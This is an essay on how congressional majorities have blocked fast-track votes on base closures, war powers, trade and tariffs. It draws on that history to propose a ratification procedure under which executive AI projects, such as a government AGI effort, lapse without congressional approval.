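By the late 1980s Congress had tried and failed several times to decide which unneeded military bases to close. Members who favored closures in general fought to save the bases in their own districts. In October 1988 Congress gave the choice to an independent commission. After complaints that the first list was partisan, a 1990 law let the President appoint later commissions with the Senate's consent.

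There have been five rounds of base closures, in 1988, 1991, 1993, 1995 and 2005. Under the laws that created them, the commission's list takes effect unless Congress enacts a joint resolution rejecting all of it within a set period, according to the Congressional Research Service's *“Fast Track” Consideration of a BRAC Commission Report* (2015). The 1990 law allows 45 days. It also fixes the wording of the resolution, so members can't use it to remove individual bases from the list. The House still prints that wording in its rule book, *Constitution, Jefferson's Manual, and the Rules of the House of Representatives*. The President can veto the resolution, and probably would after approving the list. Its supporters would then need two-thirds of both chambers.

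None of the resolutions came close to passing. On April 18, 1989, the House rejected the first by 43 to 381, according to Voteview's *101st Congress > House > Vote 28*. The House also voted down resolutions in 1991, 1995 and 2005, and the Senate did so in 1993. The closures at stake were large. Floyd Spence, a South Carolina Republican who opposed the 1995 resolution, told the House that the year's list closed 28 major installations and changed the missions of 77 others, according to the Congressional Record.

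Most members had no major base on any one list, and they could not save a colleague's base without reopening the whole dispute. A member who stood to lose one could vote for disapproval and tell voters at home that he or she had tried to save it. That vote did no harm to the other members, since everyone expected the resolution to fail.

House leaders also had no reason to block votes on base closures with the methods they used on Colombia and Yemen. Suspending the trade deadlines left Colombia without its agreement, as they wanted for the time being, and suspending the Medicare trigger left the program unchanged. But if they had blocked a vote on base closures, the bases would have closed. In 2005 Ray LaHood, an Illinois Republican, introduced a disapproval resolution five days after the President sent Congress the list. Only enacting it within the deadline would have prevented the closures,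 according to the Armed Services Committee's report (U.S. House of Representatives, 2005). Leaders who wanted to save a base therefore needed the vote to take place, and those who wanted the closures had no need to prevent a vote they were going to win.

Congress can repeal a procedure even if its result is automatic, as it did with the Payment Advisory Board. The base closure laws were at less risk of repeal. Each round was a single event, and Congress had only weeks to stop the list once it arrived. Repealing the law would have been no easier than passing the disapproval resolution, because the President could veto either. The Defense Department also wanted to close bases, so nobody had to force it to carry out the list.

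Congress kept control over whether a new round of base closures can begin, because each round needs a new law. When the Defense Department asked for authority to hold another in 2015, Congress did not grant it.

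## Why Congress cannot bind itself to vote, and how the cases compare

The base closure lists took effect whether or not Congress voted. The procedures for war powers, trade, tariffs and Medicare relied on each chamber to follow a timetable that an earlier Congress had enacted, but the Constitution lets each chamber stop following it. The Rules of Proceedings Clause in Article I provides that "Each House may determine the Rules of its Proceedings." Under the usual reading of this clause, a timetable in a statute works as a rule of each chamber, and either chamber can change its own rule without the approval of the other chamber or the President.

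### What the laws concede

Most fast-track laws say this explicitly. The Senate's war powers procedure borrows its steps from the arms export law, U.S. Congress' *Public Law 94-329* (1976). That law describes its committee deadline, discharge motion and debate limits as an exercise of the Senate's rulemaking power. It also recognizes "the constitutional right of the Senate" to change them at any time, as it can its other rules. The Trade Act of 1974 has a similar clause for both chambers.

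The War Powers Resolution has no such clause. Anderson still treats all of its procedures as rules that either chamber can supersede at any time, because a statute cannot limit a power that the Constitution gives to each chamber. On his view, the clauses in other laws only acknowledge a power that the chambers would have anyway. The closest thing to such a clause in the Resolution is an exception that lets a chamber "otherwise determine" by a recorded vote, and it covers only some of the deadlines. At the conference stage, the law even overrides chamber rules, since both chambers must act on the conference report "notwithstanding any rule in either House" about printing or delay. A reader could infer that the drafters meant the parts without an exception to be binding, though on Anderson's view no statute could make them so.

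### When a law and a House rule conflict

The House faced this question in 1871. A law reorganizing the government of Washington, D.C., gave the District's delegate a seat on the House committee on the District, but House rules fixed the committee at nine members. Speaker James Blaine did not feel free to appoint a tenth member on the authority of the law alone, so he asked the House to decide. The Rules Committee proposed a new rule adding a place for the delegate, and the House adopted it, according to the U.S. Government Publishing Office's *Hinds' Precedents, Volume 5*.

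Six years later another Speaker, Samuel Randall, did enforce a law against the House. Congress was counting the votes in the disputed presidential election of 1876, and a law limited adjournments until the count was over. Randall refused to consider a motion that would have broken that law. The following Monday, he ruled that the House was still in the previous Thursday's session, because it could not do what the law forbade.

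The 1877 case differs because the House had passed the law only days before. The U.S. Government Publishing Office's *Deschler's Precedents, Volume 1*, a later collection of House rulings, makes the same distinction. A law from an earlier Congress cannot control the House's power over its rules, but the House has treated a law passed by the current Congress as binding. A guaranteed vote may therefore be safest for at most two years, until the Congress that creates it ends. This protection is only a House practice, and recent majorities have not tested it because the laws they suspended all came from earlier Congresses.

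The House can also use its rulemaking power to strengthen a procedure, as it did when it banned tabling motions to discharge war powers measures. Each new House since 2019 has adopted that ban, according to GovInfo, but the next House could drop it.

### Whether one Congress can bind the next

Suppose Congress wrote a fast-track law without the usual concession and declared that no later House could set it aside. Lawyers call this entrenchment, an attempt by a legislature to stop its successors from changing what it has done. The traditional view is that a legislature can't do this. In 1853 the Supreme Court wrote that no legislature can "disarm their successors" of the powers the people have given them. However, Point of Order's *Entrenchment Reconsidered (Part I)* (2013), a blog post on congressional law, notes that the cases behind this principle all concern statutes and that no court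 had applied it to a legislature's internal rules.

In *Legislative Entrenchment*, Posner and Vermeule (2002) reject the traditional view that a legislature cannot bind its successors. They imagine one law that bans bicycles from a park and can be repealed only by a two-thirds majority, and another that replaces the park's smooth paths with gravel. Either law can defeat a later majority that wants to let cyclists back in, yet nobody thinks the gravel is unconstitutional. Posner and Vermeule conclude that a legislature should be able to create legal obstacles as well as physical ones, because both can be useful. A law that is hard to repeal, for example, lets a government make a promise others can rely on.

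Julian Eule argued that Congress is the people's agent only until the next election. Posner and Vermeule reply that a company's directors are also agents, yet they sign contracts that outlast their terms. Michael Klarman distinguished between governing the present, which unavoidably affects the future, and trying to control the future directly. Posner and Vermeule think this distinction ignores the benefits of entrenchment.

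Klarman's distinction is hard to dismiss for guaranteed votes, because the only purpose of a law requiring a future House to vote is to control what that House does. The promise of a vote can still be useful, as it was to governments negotiating trade agreements with the United States, although Colombia could not rely on it in 2008.

Apart from their general argument about entrenchment, Posner and Vermeule see a problem with using a statute to fix a chamber's procedure. The House would need the Senate's agreement to change how it runs its own floor, and the President could veto the change. They call these constitutional objections "sketchy" but think they could justify Congress's practice of leaving each chamber free to override such laws. They knew of no exceptions, although the War Powers Resolution fits this practice only partly at best.

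Aaron-Andrew Bruhl, a law professor, also puts more weight on each chamber's independence than on entrenchment. He examined the subject in *Using Statutes To Set Legislative Rules* (2003) and returned to it in *If the Judicial Confirmation Process Is Broken, Can a Statute Fix It?* (2007), which considers a law that would make the Senate handle judicial nominations on a fixed schedule. Bruhl calls such provisions "statutized rules" and traces them to 1789, when the first law in the official collection set the order of business for the start of each Congress. He notes that legislators have long treated them as less binding than ordinary statutes.

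### Whether it takes a law to undo a law

Bruhl also raises the strongest argument against letting one chamber suspend these procedures. They are part of the U.S. Code, and Congress enacted them as it enacts any law. *INS v. Chadha* seems to mean that only another statute can undo a statute. If so, the House could not suspend section 7 by resolution, just as it could not repeal a tax that way.

This argument is weakest against laws with the usual concession. The President signed that concession with the rest of the law, so the law allows a chamber to suspend the timetable. The argument is stronger against the parts of section 7 that have no exception.

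But the Court in *Chadha* was concerned with measures that change the rights and duties of people outside Congress. A special rule changes only what members can do on the floor, and the Court also acknowledged that each chamber can act alone on some internal matters. The Congressional Review Act, a law on disapproving agency regulations, similarly preserves each chamber's right to change the rules "so far as relating to the procedure of that House". The House therefore could not use a special rule to extend the President's 60-day limit or stop a base from closing, because those provisions govern the executive branch.

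It would also be odd if only a law could change section 7, because a President could then veto a change in how the House schedules votes on that President's own wars. Early American legislatures had fought to keep executives out of such matters. In the early 1770s, Georgia's assembly spent two years arguing with the governor over who should be its Speaker, according to the Heritage Foundation's *Essay No. 26*. Six early state constitutions then gave legislatures control of their own rules, and the federal drafters of 1787 did the same for Congress.

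The Constitution's wording slightly supports the opposing view. Point of Order's *Rules, Entrenchment and the Conscientious Senator* notes that each House may "determine" its rules, while another clause lets Congress "make Rules" for the armed forces. "Determine" can mean to find out what something already is. If the drafters chose the word for that reason, a chamber may have less freedom to drop an established procedure than its leaders assume. However, the Supreme Court has described the clause on each House's rules as a power to make them.

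As Posner and Vermeule note, the National Emergencies Act provides that no later law supersedes it unless that law names the act and declares that it supersedes the act. This requirement applies to laws but not to a chamber's rules, so the House's 2025 tariff rules did not have to satisfy it.

### Why courts are unlikely to order a vote

The leading case on the clause is the U.S. Supreme Court's *United States v. Ballin* (1892), which arose from an 1890 House vote on a bill to tax worsted cloth as wool. Members voted 138 to 0 for the bill, but 189 did not vote, and the House needed a majority of its members present to do business. Under a new rule, the Speaker also counted 74 members who were in the hall but had not voted, which brought the total present to 212, enough for a majority. Importers who objected to the tax argued that the bill had never passed.

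The Court upheld the rule. It held that a chamber may not ignore the Constitution or violate fundamental rights, and that its methods must be reasonably related to the result it wants. Within those limits, its power over its rules is "beyond the challenge of any other body or tribunal". A chamber can change its rules as often as it likes, however long the old ones have been in force. A special rule that suspends a fast-track timetable would probably pass this test easily.

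Courts can still hear some disputes about procedure under *Ballin*. The Court heard that case because the importers' tax bill depended on whether the House had passed a law. When House leaders prevent a vote, there is no new law to challenge, and the people with the clearest complaint are members of Congress. Tom Campbell and his colleagues in Congress sued over Kosovo and lost.

Courts have also declined to enforce a procedure written into a statute. The Alaska Natural Gas Transportation Act barred each chamber from considering certain resolutions on energy policy. In *Metzenbaum v. FERC* (1982), which Posner and Vermeule cite, a federal appeals court held that courts could not decide whether Congress had broken the act's procedural requirements. This is the closest precedent for a lawsuit over section 7, and it favors House leaders.

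Judge Emmet Sullivan also dismissed a challenge to the filibuster by the advocacy group Common Cause, which argued that the Senate's 60-vote rule was unconstitutional. According to Point of Order, he found nothing in the Constitution that expressly limits how the Senate decides to end debate. *Interpreting by the Rules*, an article in the Texas Law Review, argues more generally that the Constitution prohibits courts from enforcing legislative rules against Congress, and describes those rules as guidelines that must ultimately give way to politics.

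### The cases side by side

Neither statutes nor courts can reliably force a vote, so the outcome has depended on what each majority wanted and could get its members to support. The table groups the main cases by method.

| Case | Who acted | Instrument | Vote | How openly | Whether a vote came later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Removing privilege** | | | | | |
| Colombia trade agreement, April 2008 | House Democrats | Special rule on this subject alone | 224–195 | Full debate | In 2011, under a new majority and President |
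| Medicare trigger, July 2008 | House Democrats | Resolution on this subject alone | 231–184 | Full debate | No; the next House suspended it again |
| Yemen, November 2018 | House Republicans | Rule for a wolf bill | 201–187 | Opening speech left it out | In February 2019, under a new majority |
| Yemen, December 2018 | House Republicans | Rule for the farm bill | 206–203 | Added the night before; defended in debate | In February 2019, under a new majority |
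| Syria, December 2019 | House Democrats | Rule for an insider trading bill | 225–196 | Presenter mentioned only the date reserved for a motion | Sponsor apparently did not use the date |
| Iran, January 2020 | House Democrats | Rule for an Iran resolution | 226–193 | Opening speech left it out | At once, but members could not force another |
| **Stopping the clock** | | | | | |
| Tariffs, 2025–26 | House Republicans | Rules for other measures | Three passed; the next failed, 214–217 | Worded as a way of counting days | In February 2026, after the fourth rule failed |
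| **Denying that the measure qualifies** | | | | | |
| Persian Gulf, June 1988 | Senate majority | Point of order | 54–31 | Direct vote on the objection | Measure went back to committee |
| Yemen, February 2019 | House Republicans, then the Senate Parliamentarian | Unrelated amendment | 424–0 | Amendment did not concern the war | On a Senate resolution, within seven weeks |
| Venezuela, January 2026 | Senate Republicans | Point of order | 50–50, with Vance breaking the tie | Direct vote on the objection | Supporters lacked the 60 votes they then needed |
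| **Postponing the vote** | | | | | |
| Iran, May 2026 | House Republican leaders | Delayed roll call | None needed | In public, after the debate | Two weeks later |

Both parties have done this about equally often. GovInfo lists five orders from 1993 to 2023 that made section 7 inapplicable. The last is from March 8, 2023, the day the House rejected a resolution on Syria, so it apparently removed the resolution's privilege but still gave it a vote. The Yemen orders of 2017 and November 2018 and the first Syria rule of 2019 bring the total to eight, four under Democratic majorities and four under Republican ones.

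House leaders suspended procedures openly in 2008, but in 2018 and 2019 they did so in the rules for other bills. They may have learned that this was easier, but the subject probably mattered too. Many Democrats were willing to defend a delay on Colombia, while few Republicans in 2018 wanted to explain why the House should not vote on Yemen.

Blocked votes that did eventually take place usually followed a change in who controlled the floor. The votes on Colombia and Yemen came only after a new majority took over, and the tariff vote came only when a few Republicans stopped supporting their leaders. By then the resolutions could no longer end a policy early or show opposition while the decision was new, as their sponsors had first wanted.

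The House and Senate use different methods because their rules differ. A House majority can adopt a special rule in an afternoon, but senators could filibuster a resolution to suspend a fast-track procedure. Posner and Vermeule point out that the Senate's rules also protect the filibuster from simple repeal. A Senate majority therefore finds it easier to leave the procedure in place and vote that a particular measure does not qualify.

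These differences limit what winning the constitutional argument would achieve. If a court held that only a law could change section 7, a House majority could no longer use a special rule to remove a resolution's privilege or stop the clock. But a majority in either chamber could still decide that there were no hostilities, and House leaders could still postpone a roll call. They would claim to be applying the law or an ordinary scheduling rule rather than suspending the law.

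Denying that a measure qualifies for a fast vote can also be legitimate. Someone has to decide whether US forces are in hostilities, and a resolution about a war that has ended should not qualify. But the members who decide would otherwise have to vote on the war, so they have an incentive to find that it is over.

### The case for leaders' control

The House adopts a special rule by majority vote, so its leaders can argue that using one to block a measure is majority rule. Akhil Amar, in *AUC on Filibuster Chapter 9* (2025), accepts that House rules can keep a matter from reaching a simple majority vote, but notes that the House authorizes those rules by a simple majority at the start of each Congress. In the Senate, by contrast, a minority can block a bill that most senators support.

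This defense works best when members vote only on the delay, as they did on Colombia. It works less well for the farm bill rule, because a member who opposed the Yemen provision had to risk holding up the farm bill. It also depends on members voting the same way on procedure as on policy, which they did not do on tariffs in February 2026.

Posner and Vermeule offer a deeper reason for letting leaders set the agenda, which is that there may be no single majority view to follow. Imagine a House split into three equal groups over a war:

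| Group | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Withdraw | Keep fighting at the same level | Escalate |
| B | Keep fighting at the same level | Escalate | Withdraw |
| C | Escalate | Withdraw | Keep fighting at the same level |

Groups A and C prefer withdrawing to fighting on at the same level. Groups A and B prefer fighting on at the same level to escalating. But groups B and C prefer escalating to withdrawing, so every option loses to another by two to one. This is the Condorcet paradox. If the House votes on the options in pairs, the winner depends on the order of the votes, which somebody has to choose.

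The paradox is a good reason to have an agenda but a weaker reason to keep one option off it. In a forced vote on withdrawal, a majority can choose between leaving and the present policy. It might regret its choice if escalation came up next, but leaders who worry about this can schedule a vote on that alternative too, as the House did when it voted on four measures about Kosovo in one day.

Leaders also complain that members use forced votes to send messages. Of the twelve section 5(c) resolutions that the House voted on between 1993 and 2023, five lost by more than 200 votes, and their sponsors must have known they would lose. Members can also force repeated votes to wear down the other party or produce material for campaign advertisements. But a member who wants a record of where everyone stands on a war is sending a message too, and section 7 exists partly to allow that. It would be hard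 to write a rule that allowed votes for that purpose but blocked votes forced for party advantage.

Forced votes on war powers have taken little time so far. The House debated the Iran resolution of May 2026 for about 45 minutes. The Senate voted on 11 motions to discharge Iran resolutions between March and July, and the law allows an hour's debate on each, so they took at most 11 hours of debate over five months. Forced votes would take more time if Congress promised fast votes on many more subjects. The worry that they would crowd out other business is reasonable in principle, since 435 members could force enough votes to fill any calendar.

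Thomas Jefferson's manual of procedure, which *Deschler's Precedents* quotes, makes the opposing case for fixed rules. It argues that having a rule matters more than what the rule is, because without one a legislature's business is subject to "the caprice of the Speaker". A procedure that leaders suspend whenever they expect to lose gives members little certainty.

A House majority that thought section 7 wasted its time could vote to repeal it, and would have to defend the repeal on its merits. Congress has never amended the War Powers Resolution. House majorities have instead kept the procedure and suspended it for particular wars.

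## How a law could secure votes on AI decisions

Either chamber of Congress could suspend the timetable in a law requiring votes on AI decisions, so the law could not guarantee a vote. Its drafters could still decide what happens if no vote is held. They could write a ratification regime, a law under which an executive decision lapses, or cannot take effect, unless Congress votes to approve it.

### Which decisions Congress might vote on

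The government could start its own project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches or exceeds human ability in all cognitive areas. In 2024 a congressional commission on relations with China proposed a program modeled on the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs (Tong, *US government commission pushes Manhattan Project-style AI initiative*). *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) examines a scenario in which the government takes direct control of AGI development, which now happens mostly in private companies.

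In June 2026 Pat Harrigan, a North Carolina Republican, submitted an amendment to the annual defense bill on the same subject. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026) would require the Defense Department to assess the value of a "centralized, highly secure" AGI project under its own leadership. The Armed Services Committees would get annual reports and briefings, with a classified annex on China. The amendment does not provide for a vote on whether to start the project.

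The government could also use AI in work where abuse would do the most harm, such as criminal investigations, domestic intelligence and military deployments at home. O'Keefe (2026), in *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments*, argues that such uses should require Congress's approval because AI could remove the restraint that human staff now place on the President. Soldiers and civil servants have to obey the law, can be prosecuted if they break it, and sometimes resist orders. An AI system could be built to obey every order, and one system might do the work of a whole department. The Senate already confirms the people who run departments, and O'Keefe thinks the design of such a system would matter at least as much as who those people are.

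Finally, the President could take emergency control of AI companies, or extend that control after a crisis. The Defense Department has already put pressure on one developer, Anthropic, by designating it a supply chain risk. In March 2026 a federal judge granted Anthropic a preliminary injunction in that dispute.

### What current proposals provide

The best-known bill, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, would leave later decisions to the executive branch. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced it in September 2026. It would ban AI that exceeds human abilities in most tasks or could disempower humanity. It would also pause work on systems trained with 10^25 or more computing operations (Stan, 2026, *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*). The pause would end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had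 set clear rules.

Companies would then submit their development plans to the department and need its final approval before releasing a system to the public, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). The sponsors, Sanders and Casar, mention no vote in Congress on any of this in their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. A President who wanted development to resume could staff the department quickly and have it write loose rules, while one who wanted the pause to continue could leave posts empty. Congress would keep its usual influence over budgets and appointments, but that would not give members a vote on whether the rules were good enough.

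An earlier bill by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal does require one later vote. The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025) would create a testing program in the Energy Department for systems trained with more than 10^26 operations. Developers that did not take part could not release their systems and would pay at least $1 million a day in fines. The Secretary of Energy could propose a new definition of the covered systems, but it would take effect only if Congress enacted a joint resolution approving it.

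The bill would require Congress to ratify a new definition by resolution, but it includes no floor procedure for doing so. It sets no deadline for the vote, does not fix the resolution's wording and does not make the resolution privileged in either chamber. If leaders did nothing, the old definition would stay in force, even if developers had learned to build dangerous systems with less computing power.

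The Hawley-Blumenthal bill gives Congress no specific vote on larger questions. The program would develop options for managing superintelligence, including "potential nationalization". The Secretary would send Congress a plan for permanent oversight within 360 days and update it every year, but Congress would not have to vote on it. The program would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it, so its supporters would eventually need a vote, and the bill gives them no guaranteed way to get one.

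Another Sanders bill, the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), would stop the construction of new data centers until Congress enacted safeguards against the dangers of AI. The moratorium would continue until a new law "expressly terminates" it, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bernie Sanders and AOC announce bill placing moratorium on AI data centers*. The bill is about private construction rather than an executive decision, but it shows how a law can keep a restriction in place by default, so that the people who want to go ahead have to get a vote.

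O'Keefe's article comes closest to proposing a ratification regime for the executive branch. Congress would list "Protected Use Cases" and ban AI from them by default. To use a system in one of them, the President would send Congress a detailed proposal covering the system, its safeguards, its test results and who could operate it. Congress could amend the proposal and would approve it by ordinary legislation. Narrow AI systems, along with testing and development, would be permitted in advance.

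Because O'Keefe relies on ordinary legislation, a committee could ignore a proposal, House leaders could refuse to schedule it, and 41 senators could filibuster it. In all three cases the ban would remain, which protects the public from an unapproved system, but a majority that supports a good proposal would have no way to vote for it.

Presidents can expand their role without waiting for Congress. In early June 2026, the White House issued an executive order asking for early access to AI models for oversight, FedScoop reported. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) notes that in the same week, OpenAI published its own blueprint for federal rules and Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a bipartisan draft bill. The draft would write a federal AI standards center into law.

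### A procedure built from past failures

The following procedure is an original design, inferred from how majorities have avoided votes on war, trade and tariffs. No bill or article cited here contains it, and its dates and thresholds are illustrative.

**When the clock starts.** Presidents have avoided filing the kind of report that clearly starts the 60-day limit on hostilities. An AI law should therefore count its 60 days from an event, such as a department first committing money to a project or the President signing an order to take control of a company. Committees can't work on something they don't know about, so their time would run from the President's notice, due within 48 hours. The 60 days would already be running, so a late notice would use up the President's own time.

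A President might send no notice, so the law could let the Comptroller General, who heads Congress's audit office, certify that a project had begun. That certificate should only start the procedure in Congress, because the Supreme Court held in *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986) that an officer whom Congress can remove may not exercise executive power.

**What qualifies.** The Senate stopped the Venezuela resolution by voting that there were no "hostilities", a term the law does not define. Current AI bills contain similarly vague terms. The Sanders-Casar bill covers systems with "the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate" AI research, and Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) notes that people could dispute what counts as "greatly".

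Amounts of money, numbers of computing operations and signed orders are easier to check. A project could qualify by meeting any one of several such tests. Related contracts would be added together so that a department could not split a contract to stay below the spending limit. Numbers go out of date, and the two main bills already set computing thresholds that differ by a factor of ten, but a test based on money or a signed order would still work if the computing threshold became useless.

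**Fixed text.** The resolution would be a single sentence approving, for one year, the project described in the President's notice of a given date. The Clerk of the House and the Secretary of the Senate, who keep the two chambers' records, would file it automatically, so no leader could prevent its introduction. Members could not amend it or send it back to committee with changes, so opponents could not end its fast-track status by adding unrelated words, as they did with the House's Yemen resolution in 2019.

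A fixed text conflicts with O'Keefe's plan, under which Congress could add safeguards of its own, because members would have to accept or reject the whole project. Committees would need to bargain earlier, as they normally do on trade agreements, by commenting on a draft before the President sent it. President Bush skipped the informal drafting session on the Colombia trade agreement in 2008. A President who did that here would risk having the project rejected, but could then send a revised version.

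The law could require Congress to give its approval by **joint resolution**. Approval would change what the executive branch may legally do, so under *INS v. Chadha* it has to pass both chambers and go to the President. The veto, which makes resolutions against a war hard to enact, would hardly matter here, because a President has no reason to veto approval of his or her own project.

After 15 calendar days, both committees would automatically be discharged from considering the resolution. Any member could then move to take it up, and that motion could not be debated. The chamber would debate the resolution for at most ten hours and then vote immediately, and the presiding officer could not postpone the roll call.

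Both chambers would consider identical resolutions at the same time, and once one chamber passed its copy, the other would vote on that text. This design would give both chambers a dependable fast track for the same measure, which neither war powers procedure does.

**A separate vote on any waiver.** A chamber could suspend these rules only by adopting a resolution that dealt with nothing else, in a recorded vote after an hour's debate. The House already has a weaker device for unfunded mandates, which are costs that federal law imposes on state and local governments. Under a 1995 law, a member can object to a special rule that waives the limits on these mandates. The House then debates for 20 minutes and votes on whether to consider the rule.

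A later majority could ignore the requirement for a separate vote too, because each chamber controls its own rules. But leaders would have to suspend that requirement openly before they could block a guaranteed vote through a provision in the rule for an unrelated bill, such as a farm bill. In 2018, some Democrats supported the farm bill rule for a reason that would not have applied to a separate vote on Yemen.

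### What changes when authority lapses

The strongest part of the design is a rule outside the floor procedure that would end the project's legal authority and funding after 60 days without approval.

When members try to end a war, the President's allies gain by preventing a vote, because the forces usually stay where they are. If a project needs approval to continue, preventing the vote ends it. The change also reverses the arithmetic, assuming every member votes:

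| | Congress tries to stop a project by joint resolution | The project needs approval |
|---|---|---|
| If Congress never votes | The project continues | The project ends |
| Votes that keep it going | 146 representatives or 34 senators, enough to sustain a veto | 218 representatives and a Senate majority, or 50 senators with the Vice President |
| What opponents need | 290 representatives and 67 senators | A majority against it in either chamber |

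The House's 1999 votes on Kosovo show how much it matters what happens by default when Congress doesn't approve an action. The House tied on authorizing the bombing, and the bombing continued. Under a ratification regime, the tie would have required it to stop at the deadline.

The War Powers Resolution already has a lapse of this kind in its 60-day limit, but Presidents have escaped it by disputing what counts as hostilities. The resolution also has no automatic ban on spending. An AI law should therefore state that no money from any source may pay for an unapproved project after day 60. It should also state that a later spending bill does not count as approval unless the bill names the project and expressly approves it. The War Powers Resolution has a similar clause about spending bills and the use of force.

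O'Keefe suggests civil and criminal penalties for federal employees who willfully break the ban and for vendors who willfully help them. O'Keefe compares these penalties to those in the Antideficiency Act, which bars federal employees from spending more than Congress has provided. Contracting officers and companies would then have a personal reason to check whether Congress had approved the project.

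Courts would also have a clearer basis for ruling. They have been unwilling to order Congress to hold a vote, but a company under government control could argue that the control became illegal on day 61. Anthropic's injunction shows that an AI company can sue the executive branch and win at least temporary relief. Anyone harmed by a secret project might not know enough to sue, so the penalties would matter more in those cases.

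The drawback is that leaders could end a project by doing nothing. A Speaker who disliked the project might try to keep the vote off the floor, even if most members supported the project. A Speaker with no strong view could demand unrelated concessions for allowing the vote, and could do so again at each annual renewal. The fast track would still be necessary, but it would now mainly protect the President and the project's supporters.

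Whether to accept this drawback depends on which mistake would be worse. President Trump told the United Nations in September 2026 that "whoever wins superintelligence wins". Someone who agrees will think that stopping a project for lack of a vote helps China. Someone who fears that a President could use such a project to escape other checks will want it to stop unless both chambers agree. The second worry seems stronger for a secret project under the President's direct control, because another vote can end a mistaken pause, while a President who already has the resulting AI system may be hard to restrain.

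After 60 days, a project will have staff, contracts and perhaps a working system, so members may approve it to avoid blame for shutting it down. Requiring approval before the project begins would prevent this but delay the start by several weeks.

During a lapse, training and use of the AI system would stop, but money for its security should continue, since a foreign government could still steal the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. The law would have to define this exception narrowly, or a department might keep the whole project going by calling it security work.

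### An invented project in 2027

Suppose the Defense Department signs a $4 billion contract on Monday, June 7, 2027, for a classified project to build AGI. The law covers any such project above $1 billion. The House plans to be away from July 23 to September 6. June 7 is day 1 in the table.

| Date | Day | Step |
|---|---|---|
| Monday, June 7 | 1 | The department signs the contract and the 60 days begin |
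| Wednesday, June 9 | 3 | The President's notice is due |
| Thursday, June 10 | 4 | Officers of both chambers file identical resolutions |
| Thursday, June 24 | 18 | Last day for the committees |
| Friday, June 25 | 19 | Any member may call up the resolution |
| Thursday, July 1 | 25 | Last day for both chambers to vote |
| Thursday, August 5 | 60 | Last day of authority and money without approval |

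If everyone keeps to the timetable, the President has five weeks left after the votes to revise a rejected project and try again.

Now suppose the President delays the notice until June 28. The last day for the votes moves to July 20, but the August 5 date does not change, so the President loses 19 days. If the notice arrives after June 30, the last day for the votes falls during the House's recess, and the President may have to ask the leaders to bring members back.

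The next table shows how the methods that leaders have used against other measures would affect the project. The effect depends on whether the leaders want the project.

| Method | Leaders support the project | Leaders oppose the project |
|---|---|---|
| Special rule suspends the procedure | No House vote, and the project ends on August 5 | They succeed if a majority adopts the rule |
| Day-count rule stops the committee's clock | No House vote, and the project ends on August 5 | They succeed if a majority adopts the rule |
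| Unrelated amendment | Not allowed | Not allowed, unless the House first waives the ban |
| Point of order that the project does not qualify | No fast vote, and the administration may claim that it needs no approval | Of little use, because it supports that claim |
| Postponed roll call | They gain time to find votes, but only until August 5 | They could end the project without any vote |

Neither special rules nor day-count rules can postpone the lapse date. A chamber can change how it counts days for its own committees, but it cannot by itself extend the executive branch's authority to spend money. Leaders who support the project therefore have no reason to use either method.

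Leaders who oppose the project could use both, but they would need a majority each time. Suppose 230 representatives support the project, including 30 from the majority party, whose leaders oppose it. Even with the votes of all 205 other members, the leaders need at least 13 of those 30 to vote for suspending the procedure. If the leaders follow the requirement of a separate vote, those 13 have to vote for the suspension openly, with no popular bill attached. If the leaders ignore the requirement and attach the suspension to a popular bill, enough of the 30 may give in and vote for it, as some House members did on Yemen.

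The ban on postponing the roll call is weaker, because the presiding officer, who is the Speaker or someone the Speaker has chosen, could refuse to hold the vote. Supporters could appeal or protest, but a court is unlikely to help. In May 2026 House leaders delayed the Iran vote by two weeks without needing a majority. Opponents of the project would need to delay the vote for five weeks, from July 1 to August 5. That would be harder to do quietly, but the statute could not guarantee that they would fail.

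The law's definition of a covered project is its most serious weakness when leaders support the project. Suppose the administration claims that the contract is for ordinary military software, and 51 senators vote that the project does not qualify. The resolution loses its fast track, and the department keeps spending after August 5. The law could state that a vote in one chamber does not change which projects the law covers, but the President's lawyers would still cite the vote.

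It is harder to dispute whether a law applies when that depends on a $4 billion contract than when it depends on an undefined word like "hostilities". An auditor can read the contract, and the vendor has to consider the penalties. Still, if the administration and a majority of the Senate insist that the law does not apply, it may be a long time before anyone can prove them wrong.

Leaders who support the project could also add its approval to the annual defense bill. This would be valid even if the AI law required a separate resolution, because Congress can always change an earlier law with a later one. Members would then have to reject the whole defense bill to reject the project. But the leaders would give up the fast track and would normally need 60 votes in the Senate.

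### Voting on a secret project

A resolution could refer to the President's notice by date and leave the details in a classified annex. Congress already handles intelligence spending this way, through public laws that refer to a classified schedule. Members could read the annex in a secure room, and either chamber could debate it in closed session, as the House did over a surveillance bill in 2008. The roll call should be public, so voters know how their members voted even if members can't fully explain their votes.

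The annex would have to be open to every member. Otherwise, most members would have to trust colleagues who had read it or the administration that wrote it. Harrigan's amendment sends its reports only to the committees that handle defense, which is enough for oversight but not for a vote of the whole Congress.

Secrecy also gives leaders an excuse for delay, as the classified briefing on Yemen did in December 2018. Under the design above, the 60 days would keep running while Congress waited for information, so an administration that withheld documents would put its own project at risk.

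A public vote would reveal that the project existed. During the Second World War, only a few leaders in Congress knew what the money for the Manhattan Project was for. A ratification regime rules out that much secrecy, and some officials will think it is not worth the loss. But a project that needs enormous data centers and power supplies would be hard to hide from a foreign intelligence service for long. There is a stronger case for keeping the project's methods and location secret, and the annex can protect those.

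### Whether members could judge the proposal

Members would have little time to evaluate a complicated system, but O'Keefe thinks they are better able to judge a particular system than to write rules in advance for every possible one. O'Keefe compares this to a confirmation hearing, where senators consider a nominee's record and character without first having to define good character in a law.

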